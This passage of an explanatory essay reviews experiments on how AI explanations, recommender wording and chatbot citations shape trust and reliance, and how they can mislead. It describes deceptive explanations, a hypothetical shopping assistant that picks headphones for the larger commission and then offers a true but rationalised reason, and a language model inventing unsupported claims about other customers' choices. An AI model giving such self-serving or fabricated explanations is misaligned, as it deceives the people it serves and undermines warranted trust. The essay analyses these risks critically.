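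Some of the disagreement may be noise. Suppose 20 per cent of people follow a piece of advice without an explanation and 40 per cent follow it with an empty one. An experiment would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. Eiband and colleagues had ten in each group, and Ooge and colleagues had 12 or 13. Experiments that small often fail to detect a real effect, and they tend to overestimate the effects they do detect.

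The first step of the manipulation argument is therefore weaker than people often make it sound. An empty explanation can probably raise trust in some low-stakes settings, but nobody has shown this convincingly for AI, and a provider cannot count on it. If people recognise the explanation as nonsense, they may trust the provider less.

### Empty explanations as placeholders

Eiband and colleagues call the placebo effect potentially worrying because designers could use it to deceive people. But they suggest that a recommender system, which knows little about a new user, could legitimately show a placebic explanation until it has enough information for a real one. They also suggest using placebic explanations as a comparison in experiments.

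Ooge and colleagues advise against placeholder explanations because they might make a website seem less honest. Their evidence is weak, since the difference in integrity scores could easily be due to chance.

A better objection is that the placeholder, if it works, raises a new user's trust when she has least reason to give it. Her recommendations are the most likely to be poor, because the system has so little to base them on. The placeholder's wording would be the same whether the recommendation was good or bad, so any trust it produced would be unwarranted in Jacovi and Miller's sense. The app could instead tell her that it does not know her tastes yet and is recommending what most people like. That takes no longer to read and gives her a reason to be careful with the first few suggestions.

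## Do misleading explanations make people follow wrong advice?

A misleading explanation could do more harm than an empty one because it gives a person a specific reason to accept wrong advice. The danger is clearest in decision support, where the person might have decided correctly alone. Suppose a loan officer is about to correctly approve an applicant, but the software recommends refusal and lists the applicant's debts as the reason. If the explanation changes the officer's mind, the officer will wrongly refuse the loan.

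To test whether misleading explanations make people follow wrong advice, an experiment needs to have people decide cases with and without explanations. The law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment did not decide cases this way.

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, describe two ways a provider can lie. It can give a false reason for the model's real answer, as Le Merrer and Trédan's bouncer does. It can also report an answer the model did not give and support it with reasons that fit. In one of their examples, a bank employee who dislikes an applicant refuses her a loan, claims the AI recommended the refusal, and makes up an explanation.

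Schneider and colleagues altered explanations that show which words led a model to its classification of a text. They hid certain words or distorted how much each word counted, and found in an experiment with 200 people that deceptive explanations can fool people. But someone can believe a false account of a model's reasoning without making a worse decision, because the model's answer may still be right.

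### Staying closer to bad advice

*Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) tested misleading explanations on questions that people could hardly judge. The 162 participants used medical, weather or water-quality data to predict whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. After each answer, they saw a prediction from a system called SAL3 and could change their answer. SAL3 chose its predictions at random, and the researchers picked cases so that half the predictions were wrong.

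Some participants, chosen at random, also saw explanations. One stated that 86.36 per cent of people with similar characteristics had a low risk of stroke. The percentage came from real data, but SAL3 had not used that data, and the explanation did not mention how many similar people there were. If fewer than 60 per cent of similar cases supported a prediction, the program gave a different kind of explanation that left out the percentage.

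These explanations raised both reported trust and reliance. When participants disagreed with SAL3, an explanation multiplied their odds of switching to SAL3's answer by about 2.2, which would raise a 33 per cent chance to about 52 per cent. The margin of error is wide, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large. Participants who saw explanations were also more confident in their final answers.

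Sadeghi and colleagues did not separate switches to wrong answers from switches to right ones. Each question had only two possible answers, so whenever a participant and SAL3 disagreed, one of them was right. Because SAL3 answered at random, if participants' first answers were right 60 per cent of the time, SAL3 would have been wrong in about 60 per cent of the disagreements, and extra switching would have lowered participants' accuracy. If participants were only guessing, switching would not have lowered their accuracy on average, but they would still have gained confidence and trust that random advice did not justify.

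People may also stay close to bad advice even when the evidence against it is in front of them. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to read six job applicants' CVs and rate how suitable each applicant was for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants also saw an algorithm's score for each applicant. Three of the scores were accurate, by a standard that psychology graduate students had set, and three were 40 points too low on a 100-point scale.

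Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five facts, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, had affected the score. The charts for the low scores contained mistakes that a reader could catch. One counted an applicant's English as a weakness, although the CV described the applicant as fluent. Hunsicker and colleagues hoped such contradictions would expose the error.

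The charts seem to have had the opposite effect. Participants moved an average of 27 points away from the low scores, but those who saw charts moved less. When the scores were accurate, the charts made no clear difference. Participants reported almost the same trust with and without charts, but those who saw charts felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale).

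Hunsicker and colleagues found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, after their planned test found no evidence that explanations expose errors. Also, all the wrong scores were too low, so the experiment does not show whether charts would make people accept scores that were too high.

### Gains from right advice and losses from wrong advice

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues measured the benefits and harms of explanations in one experiment. They gave 257 medical students in China 15 cases each. For each case, a student divided 100 points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from an AI, and divided the points again. The AI was right about 73 per cent of the time. Some students saw only its advice, while others also saw clinical reasons, such as the patient's symptoms and test results. Accurate answers increased both the students' pay and a donation to patients.

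The table shows how many points, on average, the students gave the correct diagnosis after seeing the advice.

| Situation | Advice only | Advice with reasons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, all students | 87.4 | 93.7 | +6.3 |
| AI wrong, all students | 14.3 | 9.4 | −4.9 |
| AI right, student wrong at first | 74.6 | 88.4 | +13.8 |
| AI wrong, student right at first | 35.7 | 21.3 | −14.4 |

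The last row is the clearest evidence of overreliance. These students first gave the correct diagnosis about 80 points. Wrong advice alone cut this to 36, and wrong advice with reasons cut it to 21. The advice therefore caused most of the drop, and the reasons added about 15 points to it.

The paper is an undated, unfinished draft, and its figures conflict. The abstract reports a gain of 4.3 points from explaining right advice and a loss of 4.6 from explaining wrong advice, while the main text reports 6.0 and 4.4. In every version of the figures, explanations helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong.

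Because the AI was usually right, explanations raised accuracy overall by about 3 points. They would do more good than harm whenever

*a* × gain > (1 − *a*) × loss

where *a* is the share of advice that is right. With the figures in the table, the break-even point is 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or about 44 per cent. With those in the abstract, it is about 52 per cent. This assumes that the gain and loss would stay the same for a more or less accurate AI. Even above the break-even point, the patients who benefit are not the ones who are harmed.

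Khanna and colleagues did not use a trust questionnaire, but they did ask students how much they expected to learn from each piece of advice. Students who were due to receive reasons expected to learn slightly more. The researchers also calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify each student's change of mind. If a student gives a diagnosis probability *p* and an AI with accuracy *a* then recommends it, Bayes' rule puts the new probability at

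*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)/4)

The formula includes a 4 because it spreads the AI's errors evenly over the other four diagnoses. A student who gave a diagnosis a 5 per cent chance should raise it to about 36 per cent if the AI is right 73 per cent of the time. If she raises it to 61 per cent, she is treating the AI as about 88 per cent accurate.

On average, students who saw reasons treated the AI as 88 per cent accurate when it was right and 79 per cent accurate when it was wrong. Without reasons, the figures were 84 and 76 per cent. Reasons therefore made right and wrong advice more convincing by a similar amount, and did little to help students tell them apart.

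Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for helpful and harmful effects in people's beliefs about an AI. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then showed them an AI's recommendation. The researchers had altered some of the AI's inputs so that half its recommendations were wrong. About half the participants also saw feature-importance explanations. On average, a person switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

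Afterwards, participants rated how clearly they could see the AI's reasoning, how competent it was, and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues estimated how perceived transparency related to wrong switches. A positive number in the table means more wrong switches.

| Route from perceived transparency to wrong switches | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through seeing the AI as competent | +0.211 |
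| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

The estimates fit the idea that understanding an AI's reasoning helps people reject its mistakes but also makes them check less, because they see the AI as competent and responsible. However, the researchers assigned explanations at random but did not randomize how transparent people found the AI, so people who had often followed it may have described it more favourably afterwards.

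The explanations had little measurable effect. Their correlation with wrong switches was 0.105, and chance would produce a correlation at least that large about 14 per cent of the time. Their correlation with trust in the AI's competence was 0.097. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that explanations cause people to follow wrong advice.

### False reasons that changed few minds

In a 2023 experiment, Spillner and colleagues found no sign that false explanations misled people. They showed 80 people the lyrics of ten past Eurovision songs, with a 20-second clip of each, and asked whether each song had finished first or last. Participants then saw predictions from a supposed AI that was right half the time. For 40 participants, the predictions came with explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

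Of the 40 people who saw these reasons, 7 switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw only predictions. But median reported trust was higher with reasons (−0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2) than without them (−0.55).

Although 80 people did the task, only 31 answered the trust questionnaire, and the researchers found no statistically significant differences. The gap between 7 and 10 people could easily be due to chance. It is safer not to conclude from this experiment that false explanations raise trust and reduce reliance.

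The groups also differed before either had seen the AI's predictions. The people who would later see reasons spent longer on their first answers and got 70 per cent of them right, compared with 63 per cent in the other group. They may have switched less because more of their first answers were right.

Participants resisted the AI, but they do not seem to have done so because they recognized its reasons as misleading. Nobody pointed out that some of the reasons mentioned the singer's delivery, although participants had been told that the AI knew only the artist, country and lyrics. Of the 23 people who commented on the reasons, 10 called them at least somewhat plausible. Apparently people can find an explanation plausible and still prefer their own opinion of a song.

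Spillner and colleagues suggest that people may become attached to an answer once they have given it. This cannot fully explain the result, because the medical students also answered before seeing any advice, yet changed their answers a great deal.

### Why explanations might make wrong advice persuasive

Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the low scores acted as anchors. Anchoring means starting from a number and adjusting too little, even when the number is wrong. This could explain why the low scores lowered people's ratings, but not by itself why the charts strengthened the effect, since both groups saw the same scores. A chart might strengthen an anchor by drawing attention to weaknesses in a CV that fit the low score. Hunsicker and colleagues also suggest that merely including an explanation may make a system seem trustworthy.

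Khanna and colleagues put more weight on the story in an explanation. A list of symptoms can make a wrong diagnosis sound convincing. Some of their students saw a single recommended diagnosis, while others saw probabilities, such as 60 per cent for one diagnosis and 30 per cent for another. When the AI was wrong, adding reasons made students do 6.6 points worse with probabilities and 3.1 points worse with a single recommendation. The researchers suggest that a good story made an uncertain diagnosis seem certain, but the difference between 6.6 and 3.1 could easily be due to chance.

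Matschak and colleagues propose that explanations can shift responsibility to the AI. A person who sees the AI as the one making the decision has less reason to check it. This shift is unlikely to account for all the harm, because the medical students had money at stake on their own answers and the explanations still misled them.

These mechanisms could work together, but they make different predictions.

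| Mechanism | What should happen if it is at work | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A number pulls people's answers towards it even without reasons | Show the same reasons with and without the number |
| Mere presence | Empty reasons persuade people as much as detailed ones | Compare placebic and detailed reasons for the same advice |
| Persuasive story | Better-sounding reasons persuade more people, whether the advice is right or wrong | Keep the advice the same and vary how convincing the reasons are |
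| Shifted responsibility | Reasons mislead people less when they must answer for the result | Tell half the participants that they will have to justify their decisions |

None of these experiments made the comparisons in the last column, so the evidence does not show which mechanism matters most.

### Misreading a faithful explanation

People can also draw a false conclusion from a faithful explanation. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise an imaginary friend, Tom, on how to raise his salary. Some learned that an AI had predicted Tom earned less than £30,000. Others also read counterfactual explanations, which describe a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. According to one, the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

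Such a statement could be true of a real system. A plant could help an AI predict salaries because well-paid people may be more likely to have an office with room for one, but buying a plant would not get Tom a pay rise. People who read the explanations were still more willing to recommend such steps than people who saw only the prediction. Both groups gave similar ratings of how well the factors predicted salary, so the explanations seem to have changed what people thought caused a high salary. In a second experiment, Tešić and Hahn weakened the effect by telling people that AI systems capture correlations, which are not necessarily causal.

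The same mistake could be dangerous in a hospital. Suppose software rates patients who take a certain drug as high-risk because doctors prescribe it to the sickest patients. A feature-importance explanation would correctly show that the drug raised the risk score. A doctor who concluded that the drug caused the risk might stop a treatment the patient needed.

A reader can also mistake an explanation of how the system reached its answer for evidence that the answer is right. A faithful explanation helps only if the reader uses it to look for a mistake. The loan table at the start would be just as faithful to the system's reasoning if a bank error had caused the missed payments. In the car-price experiment, the explanations came from a standard method applied to the AI that made the recommendations, so they probably showed fairly accurately how it reached its wrong answers.

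### Where the risk is greatest

Sadeghi and colleagues argue that explanations influence trust most when people cannot judge the advice directly. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes, people could see if a suggested route went through a wall, but a stroke forecast has no such visible flaw. Schneider and colleagues prove that people cannot detect some consistent lies unless they know the subject. For example, if a system always calls cats dogs and gives reasons that fit a dog, a person who knows nothing about either animal cannot detect the lie.

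Explanations are also most useful when they give people information they could not easily work out alone. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier studies by estimating how much information the explanations could add to people's own judgement. Explanations improved people's decisions about whether hotel reviews were fake. They could add little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, a task Sadeghi and colleagues class as easy to assess. Removing explanations from every hard task would therefore prevent some errors but cause others.

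Misleading explanations can do the most harm to people who would have been right without the AI. When the AI was wrong, adding reasons to its advice lowered accuracy by 10.0 points among the quarter of medical students with the most accurate first diagnoses, compared with 2.6 points among the least accurate quarter. The weakest students' accuracy could not fall much further, because even without reasons they gave the correct diagnosis only about 9% of the time.

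Confidence is a less reliable guide to a person's risk of being misled. In one passage, Khanna and colleagues describe uncertain students as the most vulnerable, but the 14.4-point loss they cite is for students whose first diagnosis was right. When they group students by confidence, the losses show no steady pattern. In Sadeghi's experiment, explanations raised switching from under 25 per cent to over 50 per cent among fairly confident people, but only from about 10 to 14 per cent among the most confident. However, the statistical test gave no clear evidence that the effect depended on confidence.

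Experience with AI may offer some protection. In Spillner and colleagues' 2025 study, people without it hardly distinguished right advice from wrong when they read text explanations. In Hunsicker and colleagues' study, about 40 per cent of the people rating job applicants had selected applicants before. The researchers found no clear sign that the charts affected this group differently, so experience of the job itself may not help.

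## How explanations steer choices in recommender systems

Recommender systems mostly deal with choices such as which instant coffee to buy. Unlike a medical diagnosis, these choices seldom have a right answer, and they do little harm if they go badly. The company making the recommendation, however, may earn more from one option than from another. Counting wrong answers is of little use here, so researchers look at whether an explanation changes what people choose and whether they like what they chose.

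### Persuasion and disappointment

In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000), Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl made an early comparison of explanations for collaborative filtering, which recommends items that people with similar tastes have liked. According to Halimeh and colleagues, some of the explanations raised people's acceptance of recommended items more than others did, and many later studies compared explanations by how well they persuade.

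A high acceptance rate is good for the provider, but it does not show whether people liked what they accepted. Bilgic and Mooney addressed this in *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion*, a paper for the workshop *Beyond Personalization 2005*. They had people rate an item after reading only the explanation and again after trying it. They then subtracted the second rating from the first, so a positive gap means the person expected too much.

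In this invented example, one user gives three films scores out of five. The table shows the score she would expect to give each film after a persuasive explanation and after a candid one, and the score she gives after watching it.

| Film | Expected after persuasive explanation | Expected after candid explanation | After watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Comedy | 4 | 4 | 4 |
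| Documentary | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| **Average gap** | **+1.33** | **−0.33** | |

Suppose she watches any film she expects to rate at least 4. The persuasive explanations lead her to watch all three films, two of which disappoint her, while the candid ones lead her to watch only the comedy. A company that counted viewings would conclude that the persuasive explanations worked three times as well.

The persuasive explanations can mislead without containing anything false. "A tense thriller from an award-winning director" could be accurate and still lead her to expect a 5, because it leaves out the slow second half.

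The average gap between users' ratings before and after watching a film can hide errors. If an explanation makes a user overrate one film by two stars and underrate another by two, the average gap is zero, so the size of each gap matters too. The measure also assumes that the explanation doesn't affect the later rating. Someone who has read that a film is superb may rate it higher after watching it, which would make the explanation look more accurate than it was.

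### Coffee and hotels

Halimeh and colleagues tested whether the wording of an explanation can steer people between products that suit them equally well. Their 529 participants chose either an instant coffee (262 people) or a hotel in Vienna (267 people). Each person first picked the features they wanted, such as a dark roast or a swimming pool, and ranked them. The recommender then offered four products that matched their most important wishes equally well. Two of the four had an environmental advantage: recyclable or similar packaging for the coffees and an official certificate for the hotels.

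The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote two sentences about each product, and the researchers randomly gave each person one of four versions.

| Version | What the explanation added for a greener hotel | People who chose a greener product |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | Nothing about the environment | 51% |
| Plain disclosure | The hotel has a certificate | 54% |
| Framing | The certificate means that the hotel does less environmental harm | 69% |
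| Social norm | Many other guests chose the hotel for its certificate | 67% |

Half the products were greener, so people who ignored the environment would have chosen a greener one about 50 per cent of the time. Plain disclosure hardly changed that rate. Framing multiplied the odds of a greener choice by about 2.2 compared with plain disclosure, and the social norm multiplied them by about 1.75. The margins of error are wide, and the true effect of the social norm could be close to nothing. The pattern was similar for coffee and hotels.

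Participants' opinions of the explanations did not predict their choices. They rated all three versions that mentioned the environment as more useful than the preferences-only version, by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, yet plain disclosure left choices almost unchanged. Framing and the social norm also made the choice feel easier, which plain disclosure did not clearly do. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that the wording helped people choose between equally attractive options without changing their beliefs about those options.

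The choices were hypothetical. Participants were about equally satisfied with them in all four versions, but they never bought the coffee or stayed at the hotel, so they could not give the later rating that Bilgic and Mooney's measure needs. They also saw no prices, real brand names or customer ratings, all of which compete with an explanation in a real shop. Halimeh and colleagues add that nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented without removing any, often have much smaller effects in large real-world programmes than in academic studies.

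The greener products also carried a visual badge in every version except the preferences-only one, which complicates the results. The badge cannot explain why framing and the social norm did better than plain disclosure, because all three versions had it. But the rise from 51 to 69 per cent reflects the badge and the wording together. The researchers added the badge after a pilot study in which text alone had a much weaker effect.

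More seriously, the model had no apparent basis for its social-norm explanations, such as the claim that many guests had chosen a hotel for its certificate. The researchers told it to describe what similar customers "actually did", but their published prompt supplied only the person's preferences and the product's attributes. They describe no data on what other customers had bought or booked.

The researchers' audit found that 99.2 per cent of the environmental claims were supported, but it did not check the claims about other customers. A sentence could pass the audit because the hotel had the certificate, even if no guest had ever chosen the hotel because of it. The 67 per cent may therefore measure how well an invented claim about popularity can steer people.

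### A harder test with news

Explanations had much less effect when they had to overcome a strong preference. In *Explanations for Recommended Low-Interest News Articles Fail to Persuade Selective News Avoiders*, Forstner, Starke and Trattner (2026) tried to interest people in topics they usually avoid. Participants named their favourite and least favourite kinds of news, then chose between an article of each kind. Most of the articles on disliked topics came with a line meant to counter a reason for avoiding news, such as a statement that the article had been fact-checked or that it focused on solutions.

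The researchers ran the experiment with 150 Americans and then, with a different layout, with 200 more. Each person made two choices. People chose the article on the disliked topic 22 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 29 per cent in the second. The figures were 29 and 34 per cent with the most successful line, which claimed that 82 per cent of readers the person's age in their region recommended the article. However, none of the lines did significantly better than a generic line or no line.

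These experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect. The second produced 400 choices across six versions, or about 67 per version. Researchers would need about 330 per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 25 to 35 per cent.

The strength of people's preferences probably explains much of the difference from the coffee and hotel results. The 82 per cent line was a social norm, like the one that seemed to work for hotels. But Halimeh and colleagues offered products that suited each person equally well, while Forstner and colleagues set a favourite topic against a disliked one. A line about other readers may sway a close choice without making someone who dislikes sport want to read about it. When sport was the disliked topic, people chose it only 16 per cent of the time.

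If this is right, providers can most easily steer choices where people have no strong preference. Each one matters little to the person making it, but a large shop handles a great many.

Forstner and colleagues also asked people how much each line had caught their attention. In the first experiment, the estimated chance of choosing the disliked topic rose from about 5 per cent at the lowest attention rating to about 50 per cent at the highest. They suggest that an explanation works only if people notice it. If so, skipping explanations would offer some protection against steering. However, people gave these ratings after they had chosen. Those who picked the article may have remembered its line better, or may have been more interested from the start.

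The researchers assigned the lines at random, so the same article could carry the 82 per cent claim for one reader and the fact-checking claim for another. Neither reader could check whether the claim was true, and a commercial news site could present articles in the same way.

### What Facebook's explanations left out

Outsiders need to know the true reason for a recommendation to judge whether a real product's explanation of it is accurate. To test Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button, Andreou and colleagues bought advertisements. They aimed harmless holiday advertisements for Saarbrücken and Nice at people who had installed their browser extension. Of their 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one of these people. They then compared the audience they had requested with the reasons Facebook gave.

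Advertisers on Facebook could select an audience by combining many characteristics, such as interests, life events and income. Facebook's explanation of why a user saw an ad named at most one of these, apart from basic details such as age and location, no matter how many the researchers combined. Facebook appeared to favour the most common characteristic, which is usually the least informative.

Suppose a lender wants to reach people interested in both music and debt relief. If more users are interested in music than in debt relief, the ad's explanation may mention only music. The user would read a true statement without learning that the lender was looking for people in debt. Andreou and colleagues warn that a malicious advertiser could add a common characteristic to hide discrimination or the use of sensitive information.

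The explanations also listed things that the advertiser "may" have wanted, and some of these were wrong. The news site Quartz reported that an explanation could mention a location even when the researchers had not specified one. Andreou and colleagues call such an explanation misleading rather than incorrect, because the word "may" makes it technically defensible. A user who overlooks that word will still form a false belief.

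According to Quartz, Facebook responded that it aims to catch malicious advertisers when it reviews ads before they appear. Such a review might stop the lender, but it would not make the explanations of approved ads more complete.

These explanations also left out Facebook's part in the decision. An advertiser's choices determine only who is eligible to see an advertisement. Facebook then holds an auction among the advertisers competing for each user, which takes into account how much each has bid. Andreou and colleagues did not study explanations of this stage, and acknowledge that explaining it fully could overwhelm users. But a user who reads only about the advertiser's choices could easily think that Facebook merely delivered the advertisement.

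In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) studied the same button after Meta, Facebook's parent company, began letting AI find audiences for advertisers, who no longer have to name the interests they want to target. The researchers recruited 201 Facebook users and assigned each to a topic, either parenting or body weight control. They asked a random half of each group to mark "See less" for their topic, and collected everyone's ads in three rounds about a week apart.

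Marking "See less" for a topic did not significantly reduce the number of advertisements about it. The explanations did not show why these advertisements kept appearing. Most explanations of plainly local advertisements also did not mention local targeting.

Castleman and Korolova suspect that AI targeting is responsible. If the advertiser has not named an interest, the explanation has none to show and "See less" has none to block. Only 46 people used "See less" for parenting and 28 for body weight control, so the study could have missed a modest reduction in these advertisements. The researchers had also asked many participants to visit websites about their topic so that there would be relevant advertisements to count. Those visits may have led to more such advertisements, although the researchers argue that browsing should not make "See less" less effective.

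### Sponsored recommendations

Facebook labels its advertisements, but a payment can influence a shopping assistant's answer without being disclosed. This happened when the navigation assistant sent Alice past shops that paid for customers.

Suppose an assistant earns €8 when a customer buys one pair of headphones and €3 when she buys another. She asks for something comfortable to wear on long flights, and the assistant recommends the first pair "because the battery lasts 40 hours". That reason is true and relevant, but the assistant chose the pair for the larger commission and then looked for a good reason to give her.

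Small changes in wording could earn the company a lot. Suppose 100,000 customers a year choose between the two pairs, and better wording raises the first pair's share from 54 to 69 per cent. This is the difference between plain disclosure and framing in the coffee and hotel experiments. The company would sell 15,000 more of the first pair and earn an extra €75,000. The effect in a real shop would probably be smaller, but even one percentage point would bring in €5,000. If a language model already writes the explanations, trying a new wording costs very little.

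Bilgic and Mooney's measure could help detect overselling. Researchers could show some customers the sponsored explanation and others a plain description of the same headphones, then ask both groups to rate the headphones before and after a month of use. If the first group's ratings fell much further, the explanation had probably raised their expectations too high. Both groups need to rate the same headphones because a larger fall for sponsored products in general might only mean that those products tend to be worse.

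That test would miss the harm to a customer who likes the headphones as much as she expected but would have liked the other pair more. Researchers would have to let people try both pairs to detect it.

### Is steering harmless if the facts are true?

One defense of persuasive explanations is that they do no harm if the facts are true, every option remains available and little is at stake. Halimeh and colleagues similarly argue that their experiments preserved people's autonomy because they changed only the product descriptions. The argument has some force, since every explanation leaves something out and no wording is perfectly neutral. A shopper who cares about waste may also be glad to read what recyclable packaging achieves, because knowing only that the packaging is recyclable had not made her think about it.

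But people who read only the true fact, that a product had the packaging or certificate, chose almost as if they had not been told. The added claim about benefits or popularity changed people's choices, so that claim needs to be true as well. The researchers describe no data behind the popularity claims. Some of the claims about benefits were also overstated. One explanation credited a hotel's certificate with "helping preserve the planet for generations to come", which is more than a certificate can establish.

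A selective explanation can also mislead even if every fact in it is true, as in the music and headphone examples. Checking each sentence for errors would not reveal this. It would take comparing the stated reason with the one that determined the recommendation.

Leaving other options available helps only people who consider them. A persuasive explanation gives a person a reason to stop looking, which saves her time if the product suits her. If it doesn't, she may never find out that a better one was listed just below. In the mock nutrition app, too, the alternatives to the salad were always on the screen.

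The stakes are sometimes high. Castleman and Korolova chose body weight partly because earlier research had found that targeted advertising worsened anxiety about food and exercise among people with a history of disordered eating. A recommender that treats an advertisement about body weight like one for coffee could harm some of the people who see it.

Halimeh and colleagues warn that companies could use the same techniques to steer people covertly towards goals that do not serve them. They want companies that use such explanations to be open about trying to persuade people. They cite evidence that nudges often still work when people know about them, and that nudging can lower people's opinion of a recommender and their willingness to keep using it.

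Halimeh and colleagues did not test whether their own explanations would still work once people knew the purpose. Results from environmental nudges may not carry over to commissions, because many shoppers want to reduce waste but few want to increase the shop's commission.

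## Citations and visible reasoning in chatbots

A chatbot can explain almost any answer it gives. Someone who asks whether she can take two medicines together may get a yes, three paragraphs of reasons and five links. The text is fluent and written for her question. The chatbot's provider can lengthen it at almost no cost, but she needs over a minute to read each extra 300 words.

A chatbot's explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that chatbots usually explain why an answer is right, which may have little to do with why the model gave it. They think chatbots give explanations by default because people prefer longer answers and developers often train models on people's preferences. Such training would reward plausible explanations whether or not they reflected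 how the model reached its answer.

Many chatbots offer citations, links to pages that supposedly support the answer. Some also display their reasoning as a series of steps leading up to the answer. Both seem to encourage users to check the answer.

### Do citations raise trust?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which were at most three sentences long. The researchers randomly gave each person answers with no citations, one citation or five. The citations appeared as numbers, and hovering over a number revealed a web address. Some people got addresses from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer. Others got addresses found for other participants' questions, so an answer about the Moon might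 have cited a page about income tax.

People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations did not raise trust significantly more than one. People trusted answers less when the citations were irrelevant. The first result is less certain than its statistical test suggests, because the test treats about 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave ten of them.

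It is less clear whether irrelevant citations raise trust more than having none. According to the paper's abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the main text includes a test only for irrelevant citations that people had checked. Answers with checked, irrelevant citations averaged 7.55 for trust, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Irrelevant citations may therefore have raised trust only among people who didn't look at them.

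In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked the citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10 per cent, and trusted those answers less. The researchers think this is because people check what they already doubt. Seeing a poor source could also have lowered their trust, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. "Checking" only meant moving the mouse over a citation number, which showed the address of a page but not whether the page supported the answer.

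The researchers searched for pages to cite only after ChatGPT had written each answer. Even the relevant citations were therefore plausible but unfaithful explanations. A reader might have found support for the answer on those pages, but they did not show how ChatGPT reached it.

A much larger experiment gives clearer evidence about false citations. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI to questions such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. Reference links raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and the increase was the same whether the links were valid or included invented and broken ones. Links had a stronger effect on people with less education.

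The two experiments may have produced different results for bad citations because an invented reference can look relevant until someone tries to open it, while an address about income tax looks wrong immediately.

Li and Aral's result supports the first step of the manipulation argument better than the small experiments with placebic sentences. An invented reference differs from a placebic sentence because it falsely implies that support exists. But people's extra trust did not depend on whether the support existed, so that trust was unwarranted in Jacovi and Miller's sense. The experiment measured what people reported, not whether they acted on the answers.

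### How often people open the sources

Google puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of many search pages. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) studied these summaries for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. They recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that people clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1 per cent of visits to pages with a summary.

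In a survey for the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 42 per cent of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original source, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The Reuters Institute highlights a figure of 4 per cent, but that is a share of all respondents, most of whom don't use chatbots for news.

| Study | What it counted | Rate |
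|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Visits to pages with an AI summary that led to a cited source | About 1% |
| Ding and colleagues | Cited answers where the person moved the mouse over a citation | 10% |
| Kim and colleagues | Answers with sources where the person opened at least one | 26% |
| Reuters Institute | Chatbot news users who say they always or often click through | 42% |

These rates are not directly comparable. The 1 per cent comes from real behaviour, but it includes many searches that nobody would bother to check. Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three links and collected the summaries in April, after the searches, so they may have missed some clicks. Kim and colleagues gave people hard questions and asked them not to search elsewhere, which left the sources as the obvious way to check. The 42 per cent depends on people's memory and honesty, and people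 who get news from chatbots are unusually interested in news.

Checking every citation in a chatbot's response would take a long time. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four AI search engines, found an average of nine citations per response among responses with in-text citations. At a minute per citation, a user would need nine minutes to check one response. She also can't count on other readers to check it, because the chatbot may have written it only for her.

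### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues measured how explanations and sources affect people's decisions. Their 308 participants each answered eight hard factual questions with help from "Theta", an invented chatbot that was right half the time. Theta's answer came alone, with an explanation, with three sources, or with both. The researchers generated the explanations with ChatGPT and took the sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine. The last column of the table averages the results for right and wrong answers.

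| What came with Theta's answer | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People very often followed wrong answers even without an explanation or sources, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. But when wrong answers came with both sources and an explanation, people followed 76.9 per cent of them, almost as many as when the answers came with neither.

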